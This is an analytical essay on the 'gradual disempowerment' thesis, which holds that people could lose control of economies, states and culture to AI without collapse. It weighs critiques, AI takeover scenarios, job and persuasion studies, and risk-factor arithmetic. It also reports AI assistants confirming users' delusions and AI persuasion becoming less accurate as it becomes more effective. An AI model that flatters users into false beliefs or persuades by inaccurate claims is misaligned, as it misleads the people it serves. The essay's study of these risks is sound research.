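In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues try to explain how people could lose control of society without a collapse. The paper also appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument doesn't assume that AI systems disobey people. They say that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well for two reasons. People control them explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, which gives them an implicit reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

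In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and labour's share of output has been about 60 percent for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn their living by supplying it, and because she earned the money through her own work. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be able to do those too.

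States have needed people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and work as officials. Drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed governments to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police who obey, and officers can refuse to fire on a crowd or stand aside while someone else overthrows him. Automated police and soldiers would remove that check, and automated surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began. If machines also drafted and interpreted the law, it might take a form that citizens couldn't use without a machine's help.

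An idea that badly harmed the people who held it tended to die out with them, which limited the damage. The argument about culture is that this limit would disappear if AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to other AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and unrelated models can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The example supports only part of the argument. Models do reproduce Sydney easily, but it became famous because people found it fascinating, and companies now usually adjust their models to suppress it.

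Dependence on people's work has never guaranteed them good treatment. Slave economies relied completely on the labour of enslaved people, so owners had a reason to keep them alive and also a reason not to free them. People seem to be protected by their ability to withhold something that others need. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states and markets have done abhorrent things while they ran on human labour. They claim that such systems eventually failed if they neglected basic human needs, and that automated ones might not.

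They also explain why people would go along with their own replacement: each choice that leads to it can be reasonable for the person making it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't. Employers owe minimum wages and social contributions for a person but not for a program. Students avoid professions they expect machines to take over, which leaves fewer trained people and increases the need for machines. Governments fear falling behind their rivals.

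### A treasury that no longer needs wages

Economic and political losses reinforce each other. Suppose a country has ten million adults, and its government raises 100 billion dollars a year, 80 billion of it from wages and from what wage earners buy. After automation, the government raises 300 billion a year, nearly all from the profits of companies that run on AI.

| Billions of dollars | Before automation | After automation |
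|---|---|---|
| Total yearly revenue | 100 | 300 |
| Revenue that depends on wages | 80 | 15 |
| Revenue lost if half the workforce strikes for a month | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| Extra tax from a training scheme that costs 30 | 40 | 2 |

The last row assumes a tax rate of 40 percent. Before automation, the scheme adds 100 billion to wages over the workers' careers, so it pays for itself and even ministers who cared only about money would have reason to fund it. After automation, it adds only 5 billion, and the treasury loses 28 billion on it. A strike that would have cost the government more than 3 percent of its revenue before automation costs it 0.2 percent afterwards.

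The citizens may be better off than before. Suppose the government pays each of its 10 million adults 15,000 dollars a year, which takes half its revenue. When people lived on wages, anything that made them poorer also reduced the government's revenue. Now their income is a government expense, and cutting the payments by a tenth would save 15 billion dollars a year.

Suppose one company pays a fifth of the tax on profits. The 57 billion it pays is nearly four times all the wage-dependent revenue. If the company threatens to move abroad unless ministers relax a safety rule, the ministers have a strong reason to listen. Relaxing the rule raises the company's profits, and it can spend some of them on lobbying and advertising to win the next concession. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence policy and public attitudes.

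Fixing one part of this problem can shift the burden to another. State payments to citizens repair the economic damage, but they make citizens dependent on the state just as the state stops depending on them. Protecting people from harmful AI-made culture gives governments power over what citizens hear. If citizens get more direct power over the government, whatever can sway them can also sway the government.

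Nothing in the table prevents the citizens from voting the government out, though. Pensioners no longer work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Losing economic leverage is therefore dangerous mainly if political control weakens too. Kulveit and colleagues expect it would. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Their closest comparison is with "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or other outside sources and so can be less attentive to their citizens. Unlike those states, a fully automated one wouldn't need human soldiers and clerks.

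### What would make the loss permanent?

Losing control might be permanent because people would also lose the means to regain it. Strikes fail when nobody needs the strikers' labor, and uprisings fail against AI police that don't tire or change sides. Christiano expects some states to slow AI down and then fall behind economically and militarily. In one of Critch's stories, governments find that shutting down the production web would require a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

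Wages could also be a misleading warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the work of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which machines take over one task after another. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If that happens, workers would be doing well while they still had the leverage to object.

These arguments show that reversal would become harder, but they don't show that it would become impossible. Automated force is the most worrying because it doesn't rely on the consent of many people. But someone would presumably command it, at least at first, and a commander can change policy or lose power. The argument from rivalry between states assumes that they can't reach an agreement, even though their governments would all be losing control. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan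 for preventing the loss. That was a fair description of the field, but it is weak evidence that no plan could work, and they believe people can still intervene. They suggest taxing AI revenue to support human participation, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting what AI systems may own. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it.

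### Would it be a catastrophe if people lived well?

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people keep their wealth, and may grow richer, while AI systems direct more and more of what the economy produces. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which have better tools and wider audiences for their art than ever but little influence over the states around them. In the absolute case, people can't meet basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy or because nobody maintains the supply chains that feed them.

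It is uncertain whether the comfortable version could last. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely that humans would survive the process for long. Critch later gave a personal estimate, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, of a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to advanced AI and dies out as a result, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. But economic growth would make it cheap to keep people comfortable. If an economy grew a hundredfold, an income that once took 60 percent of output would take 0.6 percent. Those in control would still have to want to provide for people, and the supply of land wouldn't have grown.

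Even if the comfort lasted, Kulveit and colleagues would still call the outcome an enormous loss of potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing. If existential catastrophe is defined by lost potential, the outcome qualifies when the future that the AI systems bring about is worth much less than the one people would have chosen. Losing control does not meet this definition automatically. If the systems pursued good ends more competently than people do, the loss would be control itself, and philosophers disagree about how much that is worth.

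Whether people can take back control seems to matter more here than how comfortably they live. People who let machines run nearly everything have delegated their power if they can still take it back. Otherwise, they live well only as long as whatever holds that power allows it.

The scale developed by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, shows how easily an assessment can omit this outcome. They sort losses of control over AI by severity and by how hard they are to stop. Their highest category is for permanent harms of the greatest severity, such as human extinction, and they exclude human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain. That may be sensible for a guide to emergency preparation, but anyone using the scale to compare risks would find no place on it for a permanent loss of control over society that killed nobody.

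### Would loyal AI prevent it?

AI systems that really served their users could warn them that they were losing control and help them keep it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique posted in August 2025, goes further and questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. It argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that aligned AI could be better. Such AI could also increase people's effective control over events, so refusing to hand over decisions might be a grave mistake. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one participant argues that gradual disempowerment is exactly the problem that corrigibility would solve, where a corrigible AI is roughly one that lets people correct it or switch it off.

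This is a strong objection to Christiano's version, in which people lose control because they no longer understand what is happening. It is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. For example, a hundred companies might each have an honest AI adviser. Every adviser can see that people will lose control of the industry if all hundred companies hand management to machines, but also that a company that holds back alone will go bankrupt without changing the outcome. An honest adviser would therefore tell its company's owner to automate, even if it regretted the result.

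Honest advisers would still help. They could draft an agreement among the hundred companies and check that everyone kept it, which is much of what makes such agreements hard today. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list AI delegates that argue for people's interests among the remedies worth developing. But the richest people could afford the most capable delegates and strategies that need a lot of capital, so everyone else might keep losing even if their own delegates represented them faithfully.

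Competition might also make loyalty hard to preserve. Suppose an honest AI tells its owner that it can build a much faster successor, with a 90 percent chance that the successor will be loyal too. If the owner's rivals are taking that bet, he may feel he has to take it as well. After seven such bets, the chance that the latest system is still loyal is below 50 percent.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks whether society could respond to these problems as they emerge. Jedlička's examples of workers who resisted new machines suggest that it could. The answer depends on whether the signs appear while people still have leverage, and rising wages would give people little warning. But people with trustworthy, loyal AI advisers wouldn't have to wait for their wages to fall before they recognized the problem. Such advisers would remove much of the public's ignorance, though rivals would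 still have to agree on a response.

### Could people keep control as owners or through law?

People would still own companies if wages disappeared, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that ownership may not preserve their power. They cite Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. The example is less relevant to people with diversified shareholdings, because the aristocrats' wealth was in land, and someone who held a small share of every company would own part of the new ones too.

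Even people who own the right assets can fall behind, because they spend some of what they earn while an automated company can reinvest everything. If both earn 10 percent a year and a family spends 3 of those 10 points, its wealth grows by 7 percent a year. After 50 years the family is about thirty times richer, but its wealth relative to the company's has fallen to a quarter of what it was, which is relative disempowerment without any theft. Most people would also start with very little capital, and all of them would rely on courts and police to protect it. Christiano adds that investors may keep their shares in name only, while advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is having an effect.

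An automated company usually has shareholders, though, and they can demand dividends. The family falls behind only if the law lets some companies accumulate wealth for nobody's benefit. A government could forbid or tax that, as long as voters control the government. Ownership therefore can't replace political control, but the two together would protect people much more reliably than wages alone.

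The same arithmetic can be used to assess the claim that competition forces everyone to delegate. Suppose that human review of important decisions caused a one-time 10 percent reduction in the size of a country's economy. The country could bear that indefinitely, as countries now bear the cost of trials and building inspections. But if review lowered annual growth from 10 percent to 7 percent, after 25 years the country's economy would be half the size of that of a rival without such review. Competition would force countries to delegate only where keeping people involved slows growth, and nobody knows how often that would happen. It may be common in weapons and AI research, and rare in courts and schools.

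Critch acknowledges that competition doesn't always drive standards down, citing work on "races to the top" and on differences between industries. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that protective rules work only if most countries adopt them, because otherwise the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least influence. This is a good reason for international agreement, but it doesn't show that full delegation to AI is unavoidable.

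### Does it come down to a seizure of power?

Some critics think the gradual story describes the run-up to a more familiar disaster. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that at least some of these dangers are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. In a 2019 comment on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman complained that phrases such as "losing influence" led readers to imagine a future without robot armies, although AI systems would control all serious military force in the end. He also thought a partial loss of control would be unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose everything else.

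Christiano largely agreed about the ending. He expected a robot takeover to follow the slow phase quickly, perhaps within about a year, and admitted that his post was misleading about how long that phase would last. He focused on the slow phase because it included the last moments when anyone could still have prevented the outcome. That is a good reason to study it, but because he expected a takeover soon afterward, his scenario is poor evidence for a lasting, peaceful loss of control. His median expectation was also that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

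Kulveit and colleagues distinguish their scenario from an AI takeover because it requires no plot by machines and no sudden advance in what machines can do. Companies, officials and voters only have to follow their ordinary incentives. It is harder for them to distinguish the scenario from a seizure of power by people. In the invented country, a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes or military service is also easier for a small group to seize and run without them. The slow loss of control would then be a risk factor for dictatorship rather than the catastrophe itself.

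How one classifies the scenario affects which remedies look useful. Reliable AI would protect against a takeover by machines, and strict rules about who commands automated forces would make a coup harder. Neither would restore the bargaining power of the country's workers, or stop a lawful government with obedient machines from gradually losing interest in those workers. If the critics' guess about probabilities is right, this gradual neglect is the smaller part of the danger, and much of the work on takeover and coups would reduce the larger part.

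## Do history and AI use so far bear these pathways out?

Researchers have begun to measure parts of these pathways, mostly the early steps, such as whether people hand their decisions to chatbots, whether AI reduces demand for human labour, and whether it can change what the public believes. Evidence on the later steps, in which a weakened society fails to recover, comes mostly from archaeology and older technologies.

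### Dependence on a chatbot

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that people were giving up their own judgement to the AI assistant Claude. They used a sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these outcomes. A small language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". For example, a conversation had severe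 potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality if Claude confirmed the user's delusion about a government plot. It had severe potential to distort a user's actions if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

Severe potential to distort reality was the most common kind, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written. They found such signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. Even at 0.076 percent, a chatbot with 100 million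 conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality.

The grading is less certain than these decimals suggest. Over 95 percent of the model's grades fell within one step of the human grade, but that is an easy test on a four-step scale. Grading every conversation "mild" would pass it for all conversations except those that people had graded "severe". The researchers also saw only single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether someone came back every day or regretted a decision a month later. They regard their figures for actual harm as a probable lower bound. Among conversations on which users had sent feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause is unclear because the kind of person who sends feedback may have changed.

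This study finds that using AI can weaken a person's judgement, though this is rare and happens mostly in private life. It provides much less evidence about institutions. A judge who stops reading the arguments closely because a machine drafts her rulings would probably look like an ordinary office worker in these data. The definition also leaves out lost skills, unless someone needs them to see the world accurately or to act on her values. Sharma and colleagues suggest how the private and public harms might connect. People who work with AI will compete with people who work without it, and if they win while producing work that doesn't reflect their own values, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from what people care about. A week of chat transcripts can't test that hypothesis.

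### Fewer first jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence on lost work. It uses records from the American payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranks occupations by how far AI could take over their tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three-fifths. Employment of this age group in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 percent of its starting level instead of 110).

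The shortfall was 15 percent a year earlier. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. There is also no sign of widespread job loss, since total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

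Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for how much education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys.

Remote work is the main rival explanation for the falling junior share of new hires. It makes beginners harder to supervise and slower to learn, so firms have a reason to prefer experienced people even if AI changes nothing. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) finds that the jobs most exposed to AI are largely jobs people can do from home. The two rankings of occupations have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The paper examines 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United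 States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predict a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When one statistical model includes both, the effect of remote work remains and that of AI shrinks sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero.

The timing also favours remote work as an explanation for the start of the decline. The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the decline began about six months before ChatGPT came out. According to The Daily Upside, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64 percent of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic to remote work.

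Remote work is a weaker explanation for what happened later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap remains after they account for remote work, and that it kept widening through mid-2026. They also see no reason why remote work should have the largest effect where people use AI to automate tasks. Lambert and Schindler, whose data end in 2025, don't rule out large effects of AI. It seems quite possible that remote work began the decline and AI is now prolonging it, though neither group has shown this.

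Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at graduates more directly in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using a national household survey to examine unemployment from June to August 2026, when new graduates look for their first jobs. Recent graduates' unemployment didn't spike compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. The official rate excludes people who want a job but aren't searching. Including them adds nearly two percentage points to the rate, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase. Average summer rates have ranged from 6.3 to 7.8 percent since 2022, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*, so a modest effect of AI would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

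These results may not conflict. A graduate who would once have become a junior programmer and now manages a shop counts towards the 19 percent gap but isn't unemployed. Young people's employment has grown in less exposed jobs, as one would expect if many of them had made that kind of move. Other evidence is also mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. It also describes one online platform where writing jobs fell by 2 percent, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent, within four months of ChatGPT's release.

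This evidence concerns one link, from AI to lower demand for human work. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, depends on a much larger change, in which people's labour stops giving them any influence over companies and governments. A shortage of first jobs for one age group falls far short of that, and workers who have jobs have lost little leverage. The results fit better with the loop in which fewer people train for a profession and machines then have to fill the gap. Experienced staff start as beginners, so firms that stop hiring beginners will later have fewer people who can check a machine's work. That would be true even if remote work turned out to be the cause of the shortage.

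### Persuasion and elections

Bales argues that a society responds badly to trouble once its members no longer share an understanding of what is happening. AI could contribute to that loss of shared understanding if it were good at changing people's minds, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives strong evidence that it is. The researchers ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and fixed their analysis plans in advance. In the experiments on political attitudes, people rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

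Some of the human persuaders were winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
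| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the AI's lead, but the lead disappeared only when the researchers also made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, which suggests that it wins by supplying more information faster. In a separate experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for a charity.

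A campaign would find it harder to get such results. These participants had agreed to a conversation, which lasted about 14 minutes, and they gave their opinions immediately afterwards. Voters can close the chat window, and a rival campaign can use the same AI. Changing someone's mind does no damage to public knowledge if the facts are true. Worryingly, though, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate.

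Studies of actual elections have found much less. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), reviewed every case in a database of AI use in that year's elections. Half involved no intent to deceive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in Britain's 2024 general election and found no evidence that they changed the result. They were more concerned that voters had become unsure whether genuine material was real.

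That concern is closer to Bales's argument than a stolen election is. The election studies mostly examined pictures, recordings and posts from 2024, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer systems that answer a person's objections one by one. Their results make it more likely that AI could mislead many people, but they don't show that AI has made a society less able to agree on facts. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same voters for years and see whether they still accept corrections from sources they used to trust.

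### What social media can tell us

Social media is the obvious precedent for a technology whose harms build up through daily use. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* uses it to defend the paper's Trajectory Neglect Thesis, which holds that people underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use when they concentrate on vivid catastrophes or single outputs. A user's slow loss of interest in other opinions leaves nothing as easy to inspect as a dangerous chatbot answer, which can go straight into an incident report. The cause of a change can also be unclear. If someone becomes lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot use may be a cause of the loneliness or a response to it.

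A person's feed may show her only one side of an argument even if each post is acceptable on its own. The paper also cites an experiment in which people who received approval for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later. It hypothesizes that an AI assistant might strengthen such feedback loops because it can rewrite its answer in response to the user's latest objection, and some assistants remember earlier conversations. The paper doesn't claim that AI will cause the same harms.

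The evidence about social media is contested. One study the paper cites found that use was associated with greater well-being for some adolescents, lower well-being for others, and little or no difference for the rest. Experimental results are also mixed. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left reported slightly better well-being and held less polarised views on policy, but knew less about the news.

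Early experiments with chatbots are no clearer. In a three-week study, repeated use of a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their dealings with other people. A four-week study compared several ways of using a chatbot and found no significant differences between them. Participants who used it more did worse, but they chose how much to use it, so they may have had problems already.

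Social media had billions of users long before anyone settled the arguments about its effects. If it had made the average person dramatically unhappier, researchers would probably agree on that by now. Effects on trust and politics are harder to rule out, because nearly every country adopted social media at about the same time, leaving few for comparison. This is a good reason to start collecting records of long-term AI use early, but it doesn't help much in estimating how severe the harm from AI will be.

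### How earlier societies collapsed and recovered

Archaeology offers some support for the idea that societies weaken before a shock topples them. *Loss of Resilience Preceded Transformations of Pre-Hispanic Pueblo Societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) examines a yearly record of building activity in what is now the southwestern United States. Before several dramatic breaks in that record, building activity showed statistical signs of recovering more slowly from small disturbances, as the earlier model of resilience predicts near a threshold. Archaeologists have also found signs that violence, and in some cases inequality, grew as these breaks approached.

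This resembles Kasirzadeh's sequence of slow erosion followed by a trigger. But Pueblo people rebuilt in new forms after the earlier breaks. When they left much of the northern region in the late thirteenth century, they settled further south, and their descendants live in New Mexico and Arizona today.

Looking for warning signs only where a collapse occurred can also mislead. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that sometimes collapsed by chance, with no threshold approaching. When they looked only at the runs that collapsed, many seemed to show warning signs beforehand. A fair test would also count the societies that slowed down in the same way but survived.

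Larger collections of cases point in different directions. *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (Scheffer et al., 2023) examined 324 premodern states and found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries. Slow internal decay would explain that, but we can't tell from a state's age what was decaying. Many states also ended through conquest or a change of dynasty, while most of their people went on farming the same land. *Frequent Disturbances Enhanced the Resilience of Past Human Populations* (Riris et al., 2024) compared prehistoric populations in 16 regions and found that those with more frequent downturns became better at withstanding and recovering from them. This suggests that societies learn from trouble, but it is less reassuring about harms that build so smoothly that nobody is forced to learn from them.

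None of these collections shows how often societies failed to recover from collapse, because they record when states ended or populations shrank, not whether people regained what they had lost. Some local collapses were certainly final, such as that of the Norse settlements in Greenland, which died out in the fifteenth century. Humanity has survived every collapse so far, which is some evidence of resilience, although nobody would be here to record a collapse that had killed everyone.

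The history of how people lost their freedom is a better guide to a loss of control without collapse than the history of collapsed societies. Russian peasants lost their freedom in steps. A law of 1497 allowed them to leave a landlord only during two weeks each year, later decrees suspended that right, and the code of 1649 bound them to the land permanently. The state grew stronger during much of this time. These small legal changes produced a loss of freedom that lasted more than two centuries, until serfdom ended in 1861.

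Earlier recoveries often depended on rulers and employers needing people. After the Black Death killed a large part of England's population in the fourteenth century, workers were scarce and their wages rose despite laws meant to hold them down. Landlords in much of eastern Europe instead responded to the shortage by tightening their control over peasants. If AI did most of the work, even this unreliable source of recovery would disappear. Historical recoveries are therefore weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment than against an ordinary collapse.

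### Do societies have time to adapt?

The main objection to all these pathways is that AI will spread slowly enough for people to correct its harms. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Early factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until owners redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took decades. Similarly, about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by 2024, but the paper cites an estimate that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

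*AI as Normal Technology* lists inequality, concentrated power, lost trust and a weaker press among the dangers of AI, and argues that these matter far more than a machine takeover if AI is a normal technology. One of its precedents, the industrial revolution, brought harsh working conditions as well as growth. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the paper, disagree with Kasirzadeh about whether institutions can keep up. In a later essay written with the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, they agreed that an AI able to do almost everything people do would not be a normal technology if companies deployed it soon.

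The employment figures fit their view fairly well so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that nearly half of American workers use AI, yet total employment has held up. Slow spread is a strong argument against scenarios in which AI harms overwhelm a society within a few years. It is a much weaker argument against gradual disempowerment, in which people have time to object but each step brings a benefit.

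Defenders of these pathways can also reply that AI may damage society's ability to adapt. The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowering potential than to conversations in general. Most people who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still held the belief when the conversation ended. Customers normally correct a bad product by complaining or leaving, but these users' ratings would reinforce the problem, because companies use ratings to train the next model. Still, these conversations are rare, and research that looks for such problems and finds them is also a form of adaptation.

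The dispute over young workers also shows that the cause of a harm can be hard to establish, which makes it hard for governments to choose a remedy. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, economists with payroll records for millions of people still disagree about whether AI or remote work is making first jobs harder to get. Lambert and Schindler think that better management of remote staff could solve much of the problem if remote work is to blame, but that more drastic measures would be needed if AI is.

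Even a well-understood economic shock can do harm for longer than expected. Autor, Dorn and Hanson, in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), studied American districts that lost manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports. The surge levelled off around 2010, but employment and income in the hardest-hit places were still depressed in 2019. In related work, they and a colleague found that these losses also made politics more polarised. Both findings support part of Bales's argument, since an economic harm lasted and spread into politics. But the United States sent money to most households within weeks of the pandemic's arrival in 2020, so it could still respond to a new emergency.

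### From measured harm to irreversible loss

That example comes closest to showing what the accumulative pathway depends on, which is harm in one area slowing recovery in another. Researchers have measured AI's harms one area at a time, such as a gap in hiring or a shift in opinion, but hardly anyone has measured this interaction. They could start by comparing regions. If places that lost the most entry-level jobs later took longer to restore services after a flood or a cyberattack, even after accounting for income, that would support Bales's claim that harms interact. If recovery times were the same, the harms he lists would look more like separate problems.

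Permanence is harder to test, because no run of data is long enough to prove it. A Russian peasant in 1750 could have pointed to a century of unbroken serfdom and wrongly concluded that it would never end. Evidence that a loss is irreversible would have to be about the means of reversing it. Researchers can check whether strikes still win concessions in heavily automated industries, whether courts can still reconstruct how an official decision was made, and how many soldiers and police officers would have to refuse an order before it failed.

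## How can a harm without a clear pathway be weighed against a specific risk?

The usual way to compare risks is to multiply the probability of each by its severity. Suppose an AI-assisted pandemic has a 1 percent chance of happening in the next twenty years and would kill 100 million people. Its expected toll is 1 million deaths, which a planner can compare with the expected toll of an earthquake or a dam failure. The estimates may be poor, but everyone knows what they refer to. The method helps much less with a slow decline like that of the invented country whose judges stopped reading closely and whose newspapers closed.

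### Where probability times severity breaks down

The decline has no single probability, because it comes in degrees. Courts may be almost certain to get a little worse and very unlikely to stop working altogether, so the planner needs a probability for each level of decline. Alternatively, the planner can forecast whether a specific condition will hold on a given date, such as whether any court will have overruled the government in the five years before 2045. That forecast can be checked, although courts might lose their independence in ways that the indicator misses.

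History also provides no base rate for how often such declines happen under similar conditions. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord explains how a long record helps us estimate natural risks. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a 1 percent risk of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion, so the true risk must be far lower.

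Nothing comparable limits the risk from AI, whether from an AI-assisted attack or from declining institutions. Ord notes that if a hundred times as many people became able to do something terrible, we could learn very little from the past about what would happen. But the attack at least has a sequence of steps, so analysts can estimate how many people would try it, how many of them would succeed with AI's help, and how far the disease would spread.

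The planner may also count the same harm twice. Suppose half a million people die in a pandemic because they distrust health officials and refuse a vaccine. Their deaths could go under "pandemic" or "eroded trust", and a list with both entries might include them in each. Bales warns about double counting when he describes harms that interact. There is no correct way to divide these deaths between the two causes, since removing either would have saved the same people.

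Planners also have to compare the severity of different kinds of harm, such as the loss of lives and the loss of an independent judiciary. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential risk research, argues that moral values shape the field's analysis from the start. It traces the field's most influential approach partly to strong longtermism, roughly the view that our effects on the far future matter most. On that view, a decline that people repair after fifty years matters little compared with even a small chance of extinction. Someone who gives more weight to the people living through those fifty years could accept the same probabilities and rank the two dangers differently.

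### Treating a diffuse harm as a risk factor

Ord avoids some of these problems in *The Precipice* by treating certain harms as risk factors, which raise the probability of a catastrophe without having to be one. Public health researchers do something similar when they estimate how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. Let X be an existential catastrophe and f the level of the factor. The factor's contribution to existential risk is then

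Pr(X | f = f_sq) − Pr(X | f = f_min)

where f_sq is its present level (the status quo) and f_min is the lowest level that people could achieve. The result is in percentage points of total risk, so one can compare it directly with the contribution of an asteroid or a pathogen.

Suppose the world faces three specific risks, which would have probabilities of 2, 1 and 1 percent if its institutions were as strong as possible. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 3.95 percent. Now suppose AI has weakened institutions enough to raise each risk by half. The total risk rises to 5.89 percent, so the weakening contributes 1.94 percentage points. If it raises each risk by only a tenth, it contributes 0.39 points.

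| Percent or percentage points | Strong institutions | Each risk higher by half | Each risk higher by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest specific risk | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.20 |
| Each smaller risk | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| Total risk | 3.95 | 5.89 | 4.34 |
| Fall in total if institutions fully recover | – | 1.94 | 0.39 |
| Fall in total if the largest risk disappears | 1.96 | 2.91 | 2.15 |
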